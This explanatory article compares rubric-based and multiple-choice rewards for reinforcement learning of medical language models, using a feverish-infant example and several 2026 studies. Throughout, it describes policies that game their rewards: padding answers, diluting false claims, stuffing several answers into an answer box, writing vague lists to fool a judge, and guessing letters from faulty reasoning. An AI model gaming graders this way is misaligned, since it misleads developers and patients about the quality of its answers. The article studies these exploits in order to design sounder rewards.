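To measure precision, a language model splits the answer into sentences and matches them to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally. If four sentences all say to give fluids, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader separately judges whether each sentence is correct. With $R$ for recall and $P$ for precision, the reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

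$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight. The harmonic mean stays low if either term is low, so meeting a few more criteria can't make up for a page of padding.

In the fever case, suppose the grader judges both sentences of the short reply necessary and correct. With $R$ = 0.48, $P$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1, the short reply scores 0.65. The long reply scores 0.51 if half its sentences are necessary and correct, but it wins if more than about 86 per cent are. This is possible because FORK penalises padding but has no special rule for the referral, so omitting it lowers the score only through the same weighted sum as before.

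The table shows results on the medical test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the untrained model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta$ = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

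FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in recall with answers well under half as long. With $\beta$ = 1.25, recall matched the weighted sum at 35.8 and precision was 49.0. On HealthBench, the $\beta$ = 1 policy beat the untrained model on 74.1 per cent of prompts. (The paper's abstract contrasts its win rates with 10.6 and 22.1 per cent, but those belong to a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard weighted sum did worse, at 3.1 and 7.1.)

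Unlike the ProRubric policies, these beat the untrained model in the judge's comparisons. However, the two papers used different models and tests. The FORK study also took its judge's instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, who told the judge to look for padding and false claims, the same faults FORK's reward targets. When Ryu and colleagues switched to another set of instructions, the win rates rose to 84.8 and 88.6 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on that one prompt.

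The "overall preference" row uses a much simpler reward. The grader compares the policy's answer with the untrained model's, considering criteria, necessity and correctness together, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training with this reward closely matched FORK on win rate but gained only half as much recall.

The harmonic mean was important too. When the reward was a plain average of precision and recall, recall was only 26.2, because the policy could make up for missed criteria by writing fewer, safer sentences.

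FORK requires difficult judgments from its grader. In a test on 40 answers, the training grader's direct judgments of whether a sentence was necessary correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. This is why FORK shares credit among sentences. Removing the sentences with the least credit from the same 40 answers hardly lowered recall until 40 per cent of the text was gone. Judgments of correctness still depend on the grader's medical knowledge, so a confident sentence recommending ibuprofen for a six-week-old will pass if the grader doesn't recognise the error.

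### Making some criteria a condition

The most direct way to protect the referral is to give no reward to an answer that omits it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional. An answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, its reward is the usual weighted sum.

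If emergency assessment is the essential criterion, the long fever reply scores 0 and the short one keeps its 0.48. In the group with four of each, the short replies then get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the opposite of the original update. But if no answer in a group meets the essential criterion, all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. In the *RuACT* runs, all eight sampled answers failed a criterion about a quarter of the time, so a rubric writer should mark few criteria as essential.

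Yu and colleagues at Huawei tested their method on questions about images. Across three training sets, it raised the average score on 15 tests from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, while exact-match rewards raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The method changes several things at once, and they compared it with exact-match rewards rather than a plain weighted sum, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the gate itself.

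Another part of their method could help with criteria such as the clotting-factor dose in the haemophilia rubric. When a criterion has a definite value, a model only copies the value from the answer, without seeing the correct one, and ordinary code compares the two. In a test with answers designed to win undeserved credit, this approach gave it 18.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when the model could see the correct value and 21.2 per cent without the code.

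A prerequisite graph is a more selective form of gating. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a method by Lv and colleagues (2026), who mark which criteria depend on others and withhold credit when a prerequisite is missing. In the fever rubric, advice on fluids and on when to seek help again could depend on the referral. The long reply would then lose 6 of its 13 points and score 0.28. The method still gives credit for everything that doesn't depend on the referral, but someone has to choose and check the dependencies for every rubric.

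*Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids these decisions by leaving out criteria at random during training, so the policy can't count on any one of them being rewarded. Under GRPO, this can affect compensation even though every criterion keeps its share of the points on average. Suppose each group of fever replies is graded with one of the six positive criteria missing. The short reply scores higher in four of the six cases, when the missing criterion is one that only the long reply meets. GRPO gives the higher-scoring reply the same advantage however narrow the margin, so the average update favours the short reply. This works only because the two scores were close. If the long reply had led by 10 points, dropping one criterion would never have changed the order. The ProRubric experiments included neither dropout nor prerequisite graphs, so there is no direct comparison of these methods with grouping.

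### Checking facts outside the rubric

None of these changes reliably catches a wrong claim that no criterion mentions. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Baichuan's earlier medical model that adds a separate fact checker to catch such claims. The developers had noticed that once the earlier model met the common criteria, training for further points led it to add rarer clinical details and make more things up.

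During training, a small model breaks each answer into single factual claims. A second model searches guidelines and other medical sources, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Thousands of searches per update would be too slow, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or similar wording, which avoids about 85 per cent of the searches. The developers concede that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same, which is a weakness in a medical fact checker. They say a later step corrects for this, but that step also merges claims by similarity of meaning, so it is hard to see how it would recover a lost difference in dose.

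Subtracting the share of bad claims from the reward would invite two new forms of gaming. The policy could dilute its errors with many true but trivial statements, or avoid errors by saying very little. To limit dilution, the system merges repeated claims and gives more weight to those closest to the answer's main statements. To limit excessive caution, it applies the penalty only when the rubric score is already high:

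$$r=s-\lambda f,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s-0.85)}}$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $f$ is the weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims. $\lambda$ rises from almost 0 at a rubric score of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95.

If the fever reply that meets every positive criterion also recommends ibuprofen, and this is one bad claim among 20 of equal weight, its reward falls from 1 to 0.95. The original long reply has a rescaled rubric score of only 0.64, so adding the same advice would not lower its reward. The formula can even give a worse answer a higher reward. If a fifth of the claims in each answer are bad, an answer with a rubric score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.72, while one with a score of 0.75 keeps almost all of it. At the error rates the developers measured, this effect is close to zero.

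Adding the fact checker lowered the model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 65.1. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68 to 2.45 per cent, and that of uncertain ones from 3.64 to 2.07 per cent. Losing about one point to nearly halve the share of false claims seems worthwhile for a medical model. These are the developers' own figures, and the claim figures come from a more careful version of the checker that supplied the reward, so a model that had learned which errors the checker misses would still score well.

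*Baichuan-M3* also addresses missing penalties by changing the rubric during training. A model looks for hidden faults in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria to penalise them, and human experts then check these criteria. A new criterion enters the reward only if many answers violate it, and it is removed once violations have almost disappeared. This keeps the rubric short and focused on current problems. But a removed criterion can no longer penalise the fault if it returns, so the developers would have to keep testing for it.

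### Correcting the score for length

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, OpenAI has also changed the test, and its 2026 HealthBench evaluations, including those for GPT-5.5, penalise longer answers. A policy can no longer rank higher simply by including more content.

A length adjustment of almost any size would put the short fever reply ahead, since the gap is only 0.04. But it would reward the reply for its length rather than its advice, and a two-sentence reply that says to give fluids and see how the baby is tomorrow would get the same benefit.

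The ProRubric experiments also suggest that length is only part of the problem. Halving the length limit made the answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of concise answers. The only 4B policies trained by reinforcement learning that scored above 45 on appropriateness averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per answer. All of them had also trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept them close to it in other ways too.

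## Rubric rewards and multiple-choice rewards on the same medical questions

Each of these repairs makes rubric training more complicated, while scoring an exam question still only requires comparing two letters. To test whether rubrics are worth the added complexity, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same clinical questions, rewarding one for the correct option letter and scoring the other against a rubric, then test both on exams and open-ended questions. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so the evidence for either reward is indirect.

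### The missing experiment

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) came closest to this comparison in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check). They used GRPO to train two models on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. In some runs the model chose a letter, and in others they removed the options and compared the model's short written answer with the stored one. The table shows average accuracy on five medical tests, four of which have options.

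| Reward | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Option letter | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Short answer | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Option letter, harder wrong options | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Removing the answer options from the training questions did not change Qwen's score and raised Llama's by a point, even though most of the tests were multiple-choice. The study used exact-match rewards both with and without the options, so it did not test rubric rewards.

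Switching from letters to rubrics changes two things at once. The options disappear from the prompt, and a grader replaces the comparison of letters. Four training runs could separate these effects:

| | Options in the prompt | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Option letter | Short answer |
| Rubric | Rubric for the choice and its explanation | Rubric for the open answer |

All four runs would use the same starting model and clinical questions, with several random seeds each. The trained policies would answer new exam questions with and without answer options, and respond in health conversations scored by a different grader. Physicians would compare the policies' responses without knowing which reward each policy was trained on. Since rubric runs need more computation, the researchers should compare the policies after equal computing time as well as after equal numbers of updates.

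Until someone does this, the following comparison is about as far as the evidence goes.

| | Option letter | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What it can distinguish | The stored answer from everything else | Degrees of success on the listed criteria |
| Main source of errors | Correct letters reached by faulty reasoning | Wrong verdicts and missing criteria |
| Cheapest exploit | Guess, or rule out implausible options | Mention more things |
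| Cost | Almost nothing per answer | Grader verdicts for every answer |
| What a high score shows | The model can pick the answer from a list | The grader finds the listed content in the answer |

### What each reward can distinguish

In the multiple-choice version of the fever case, giving paracetamol and checking again tomorrow earns 0, and so does choosing a worse option. The reward gives no credit for a near miss or for a correct answer other than the stored one. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) checked a trained model's lists of possible answers against a version of MedQA for which experts had marked every valid answer. Of 1,149 lists, 43 counted as wrong because they lacked the stored answer, although they contained another valid one. That is under 4 per cent, so the problem is small on questions that examiners wrote to have one best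 answer.

A rubric gives partial credit, but with yes-or-no grading, an answer that omits a drug dose fails the dose criterion just as one that gives the wrong dose does, even though the difference matters in medicine. Zhu and colleagues therefore had the grader mark each criterion "correct", "missing" or "wrong", worth 1, 0 and −1 respectively. With the same consensus criteria, this change raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and the average of six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5.

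Different answers can still get the same score. With three criteria, an answer that gets two right and one wrong averages 1/3, as does one that gets one right and leaves out the other two. When all eight answers in a group had the same final reward, Zhu and colleagues paired them up and asked a judge model which answer in each pair was better. They counted a preference only if the judge made the same choice with the answers in the opposite order.

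### Correct letters from faulty reasoning

An exact-match reward never misreads a letter, but it often reinforces bad reasoning. Guo and colleagues model how likely a policy is to choose the correct option when its reasoning is wrong:

$$P(\text{correct letter}\mid\text{faulty reasoning})=(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ is how often the policy guesses at random. The rest of the time, it leans towards the correct option and follows this leaning with probability $s$, which is high if the other options look implausible. With four options, $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $s$ = 0.6, faulty reasoning earns the reward 42.5 per cent of the time. Going from four options to ten lowers this to 35 per cent. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones plausible enough to reduce $s$ to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5 per cent.

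The distractors (wrong options) in the fever question are weak. Only option A involves seeing a clinician, so a policy could choose correctly by always picking the most cautious action. A stronger distractor would be "measure again in an hour and seek emergency care only if the temperature is still above 38 °C".

Guo and colleagues tested how much the strength of the distractors matters. They trained models on general exam questions cut down to two options, the correct one and one distractor, then tested them on questions with ten options. Llama scored 49.4 per cent after training with the weakest distractor and 53.2 per cent with the strongest. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9 and 47.0 per cent. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal. The models' reasoning also became shorter.

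The "harder wrong options" in the earlier table came from a procedure that uses the policy's mistakes. The policy answers each question several times, and a wrong option counts as strong if it accounts for many of the policy's wrong answers. Over seven rounds, a language model writes new wrong options to replace the weaker ones. A separate check removes any new option that means the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" next to "vitamin B1". Such options came up for 222 of 5,000 questions, and without the check the reward would have penalised correct answers.

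To measure the effect on reasoning, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 to find correct answers with faulty reasoning, and people verified its judgments. Such answers made up 26.0 per cent of sampled answers with the original MedQA options and 11.0 per cent with the harder ones. Rubric graders also make many mistakes, but a wrong verdict usually changes only part of an answer's reward, while a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the full reward.

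### Why wrong answers agree

Answer options also make a model's mistakes more alike. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a method that trains without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. This works well in mathematics, but on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy only from 63.5 to 67.1 per cent, and the model's answers quickly became less varied.

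To find out whether medicine or the answer format was responsible, Fan and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on the same competition mathematics problems, either with free-form answers or with four options per problem. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

Suppose all 16 answers to a question are wrong and training rewards the most common one. Free-form answers may vary so much that the most common one appears only three times, so the other 13 correctly get no reward. With only three wrong options, at least six answers must match, and training reinforces every matching answer. Fan and colleagues measured this protection against rewarding wrong answers as the share of rewards that were correct minus the share of majority answers that were correct. The difference was 0.246 with free-form answers and 0.001 with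 multiple-choice options.

A stored answer prevents this failure because a majority of wrong answers cannot change it. The experiment also used mathematics problems, so it shows how having four options can affect this kind of training, but not how well free-form answers would work in medicine.

### What padding can and can't earn

Under a multiple-choice reward, the policy's answer is an option letter, which it can't pad. It can still take shortcuts, such as guessing, eliminating options or, as in *Med-RLVR*, stating the answer before doing the reasoning. If the policy has to write its own answer instead of choosing one, even an exact-match reward can encourage padding.

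Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical exam questions that called for multiple-choice answers, short answers or ranked lists of possible answers. For short answers, the reward was 1 if the stored answer appeared anywhere in the answer box, so the model learned to put several answers there. A model could do the same with the fever case by writing "emergency assessment today, paracetamol, wait at home".

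The table shows accuracy in each format, averaged over four exam collections. A language model judged whether short answers and lists were correct, with instructions to penalise answers that hedged in this way.

| Reward used in training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Option letter | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Short answer, text match | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
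| Ranked list, text match | 18.2 | 21.9 | 61.6 |
| Ranked list, judge model | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 |

The short-answer reward made the model much worse at short answers. Training on multiple-choice option letters raised short-answer accuracy by 3 points and did not change performance on lists. This is good evidence that multiple-choice training does not have to make a model worse at other formats.

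Much of the 26-point gain on multiple choice may have come from the model learning to present its answer as a letter. The model scored 13.4 per cent before training, which is so low that the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers. Asking the untrained model to reason first raised its score to 31.2 per cent.

AlphaMed also started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same questions with an option-letter reward, but its results were very different. It scored 40.5 per cent on multiple choice but only 9.5 per cent on short answers and 19.3 per cent on lists. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that its longer training or the lack of a reward for correct formatting may explain this, but neither change made much difference in their own smaller experiments. A developer who trains on option letters should therefore test open answers too, because nobody yet knows why the results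 differ.

Using a language model to check open answers reduces the problem of matching text, but the model being trained can learn to game the grader. With a simplified judge prompt, the list-trained model learned to write vague or grouped answers, and its score for ranking the correct answer near the top fell from 48.7 to 26.2.

### The price of a reward

Checking the letter of a multiple-choice answer takes almost no computing time. In Guo and colleagues' runs, training on about 10,000 MedQA questions took 18 to 20 hours on eight GPUs. The seven rounds of writing and testing new distractors added about an hour and a half.

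Rubrics need a grader throughout training. Zhu and colleagues also used eight GPUs, but four of them ran the grader. Someone also has to write the rubrics, whereas large collections of exam questions already exist.

### Exam scores after rubric training

In *ProRubric*'s experiments, exam scores hardly rose along with rubric scores, which suggests that rubric training didn't improve medical knowledge in general. The table shows MedQA accuracy from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

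| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Weighted sum | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| ProRubric | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 59.5 | 67.8 |

The weighted sum lowered the smaller model's score by 2.6 points, and ProRubric avoided that drop. The researchers warn that single test scores vary a lot between seeds, so they draw conclusions only from the order of the methods. With the larger model, both rewards changed the score by less than one point. Fine-tuning, which had given the best appropriateness scores in that study, lowered MedQA scores the most with both models.

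The contrast is sharper in Zhu and colleagues' results on nine tests. The "Yes-or-no" run uses ordinary verdicts on consensus criteria. The full method adds the three-way verdicts and the pairwise comparisons.

| Test | Untrained | Yes-or-no | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.3 | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 16.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| DiagnosisArena (difficult diagnoses) | 40.7 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
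| MedMCQA (entrance exams) | 57.5 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 76.4 | 64.8 | 71.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WritingBench | 82.6 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.0 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.3 | 45.3 | 74.7 |

The full method raised the HealthBench Hard score by 32.7 points, but it raised the average of the five medical tests below it in the table only from 53.9 to 54.3. With yes-or-no verdicts, that average fell to 52.6. The model evidently learned to write answers that meet more criteria without becoming much better at choosing a diagnosis or treatment.

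The HealthBench gain still has value. A model may know that a fever in a young infant is dangerous and still fail to tell the parent, and rubric training can teach it to give that warning. But a developer can't expect better rubric scores to lead to better exam results.

The results outside medicine are harder to interpret. The score on GPQA-Diamond, which is also multiple-choice, rose by 17 points. Perhaps training taught the model to write out more of its working, which would help more with science problems than with recalling medical facts. The IFEval result is even odder, because adding the pairwise comparisons raised the score from 44.4 to 74.7 although they affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers. Each column comes from one training run, and such a large change from so few groups suggests that another run could give quite different results.

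### What an exam score leaves open

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on answer options. Seven models received 1,035 cases, with the clinical findings spread over several messages, and then gave a diagnosis for each. Their average accuracy was 76.9 per cent with answer options and 57.0 per cent without.

Guessing explains part of the difference. If every case had four options and models guessed whenever they didn't know the diagnosis, a score of 57.0 per cent without options would rise to about 68 per cent with them. The remaining 9 points presumably come from models recognising a diagnosis they wouldn't have thought of or ruling out the alternatives.

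The gap also varied widely between datasets. Without answer options, average accuracy fell from 79.7 to 44.3 per cent on a set of public dermatology cases, and from 85.7 to 71.6 per cent on MedMCQA. On a second dermatology set, GPT-5-mini answered every case correctly with options but only 84.8 per cent without them.

The two formats differed in their instructions and scoring, so the options may not account for the whole gap. A language model matched the free answers to the original options. In a sample of the matches it accepted, two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7 per cent, so the true accuracy without options was probably lower. By contrast, Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that 7 of 15 models scored over 3 points higher on short answers than on multiple choice. However, they used different exam collections, and some models had trouble giving a readable answer letter.

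Exam scores also don't show whether a model will keep a correct diagnosis when someone suggests a wrong one. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 78.7 per cent of the MedQA cases correctly with answer options and 56.4 per cent without them. In another version, the model gave a diagnosis, was told that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong one, and could then change its diagnosis or decline to give one. Its final accuracy was 17.5 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when the same wrong suggestion came from neighbours with no medical training.

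A high rubric score wouldn't settle this question either, unless the test included conversations in which someone offers bad advice. The gaming experiments also showed that a high score doesn't guarantee better answers overall.

### Using both kinds of reward

Since the two rewards fail in different ways, a developer can try combining them. The simplest way is to train on multiple-choice questions first and open answers afterwards. Baichuan trained on checkable questions before using rubrics. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained AlphaMed further on short answers, which raised its short-answer accuracy from 9.5 to 38.4 per cent. Training it on lists instead raised its list accuracy from 19.3 to 57.3 per cent. The model kept its multiple-choice ability and didn't develop the extremely long lists that list training produced in several other models.

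A reward can also keep the answer options but grade the reasoning. Fan and colleagues had a medical reward model score every step of the policy's reasoning and used the lowest step score as the reward. An answer without a readable final choice earned 0. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 63.5 to 74.0 per cent without any stored answers, compared with 67.1 for the majority vote. When they used the average step score instead, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy on MedQA fell below that of the untrained model. Averaging let the policy offset a bad step with many good ones, a weakness shared by rubrics scored with a weighted sum. The study didn't include a run with stored answers, so it doesn't show whether grading the reasoning would improve on an exact-match reward.

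*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) combines the two in the opposite direction, using multiple-choice questions to check open answers. To measure how often graders give credit for content an answer doesn't contain, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, the two graders kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the awards respectively, so removing the relevant content did affect their verdicts, but surprisingly little.

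Their method makes the grader stricter. For each criterion, the grader separately rates whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest rating counts. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

A second check doesn't involve the grader. Before training, a language model turns facts from the reference answers into questions with four options. During training, a small model called the reader sees only the policy's answer and tries to answer these questions. With $r_q$ for the importance of question $q$, the extra reward is

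$$R_{\text{QA}}=\frac{\sum_q r_q\,c_q}{\sum_q r_q}$$

where $c_q$ is 1 if the reader chooses the correct option and 0 otherwise. The total reward is a weighted sum of this score and the rubric score. If a reply to the parent never says when the baby needs to be seen, the reader can't find that information in it, however reassuring the reply sounds.

The reader, Qwen3-1.7B, must not be able to answer the questions from prior knowledge, so Fan and Yoon keep only those it gets wrong when given just the question and options. This filter could remove some of the most important questions. If Qwen3-1.7B can already answer that a feverish six-week-old needs emergency care, the reward won't include a question about that.

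The reader's score is also a weighted sum. If it had one question for each positive criterion in the fever rubric, with the same points, the short reply would again earn 0.48 and the long one 0.52. Guessing the remaining answers, with a 25 per cent chance of getting each right, would raise these scores to 0.61 and 0.64 on average. The check makes it harder to earn credit for missing content, but points about fluids can still make up for a missing referral.

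Fan and Yoon report higher scores than ordinary GRPO for every model and on every test they tried. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The HealthBench column covers only the accuracy criteria.

| Training | PubMedQA | HealthBench Hard, accuracy | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 8.8 | 29.5 |
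| GRPO | 72.4 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 13.3 | 34.6 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.0 | 34.9 |

These results don't show that the reader helped. The largest gains were on PubMedQA, where Fan and Yoon didn't use reader questions. On HealthBench Hard, Dr. GRPO did slightly better than *MetaRubric*, and its answers were almost as informative to the reader even though it wasn't trained for that. Fan and Yoon also didn't run a version without the reader's reward. When they kept the reader and the stricter grading but stopped the rubric from changing, the HealthBench score fell by 3.2 points to 9.9, below ordinary GRPO. Each run used only one seed, so even this comparison is uncertain.

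If a task has a definite answer, the rubric should include it, as in the PubMedQA runs. Each PubMedQA question asks whether a research abstract supports a conclusion, and the stored answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers made matching that answer one of six rubric criteria and used the other five to check whether the explanation fitted the abstract. Ordinary GRPO with this kind of rubric raised accuracy from 52.6 to 72.4 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on rubrics for other medical questions had lowered accuracy on PubMedQA.

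### Choosing a reward

An option letter is the better reward when the model's job is to choose from a fixed list, such as assigning an urgency level to each message in a clinic's inbox. This reward requires few resources, and the policy can't improve its score by writing more. It also suits an early stage of training, or a developer who has no grader that agrees well with physicians. In each case, strong distractors are worth the small extra effort, and the number of options should match the intended use. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama scored 58.6 per cent on ten-option questions after training with ten options, but 52.4 per cent after training with two.

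A rubric is the better reward when someone will read the model's answer and act on it. Rewarding a model only for picking the correct option can't teach it to put a referral first or to ask whether a baby is feeding. The developer can still keep a set of exam questions for testing, since a falling score may reveal a loss of medical knowledge that the rubric misses.

For the message about the feverish baby, a developer could use both kinds of reward. A physician would store the correct urgency level, "emergency assessment today", and a separate model would read each reply and choose the level it recommends. If the two levels differed, the reward would be zero, as with a failed essential criterion. If they matched, the reward would be the rubric score. The separate model would need the option "the reply doesn't say", because without it the model might fill in the correct level from its own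 knowledge.
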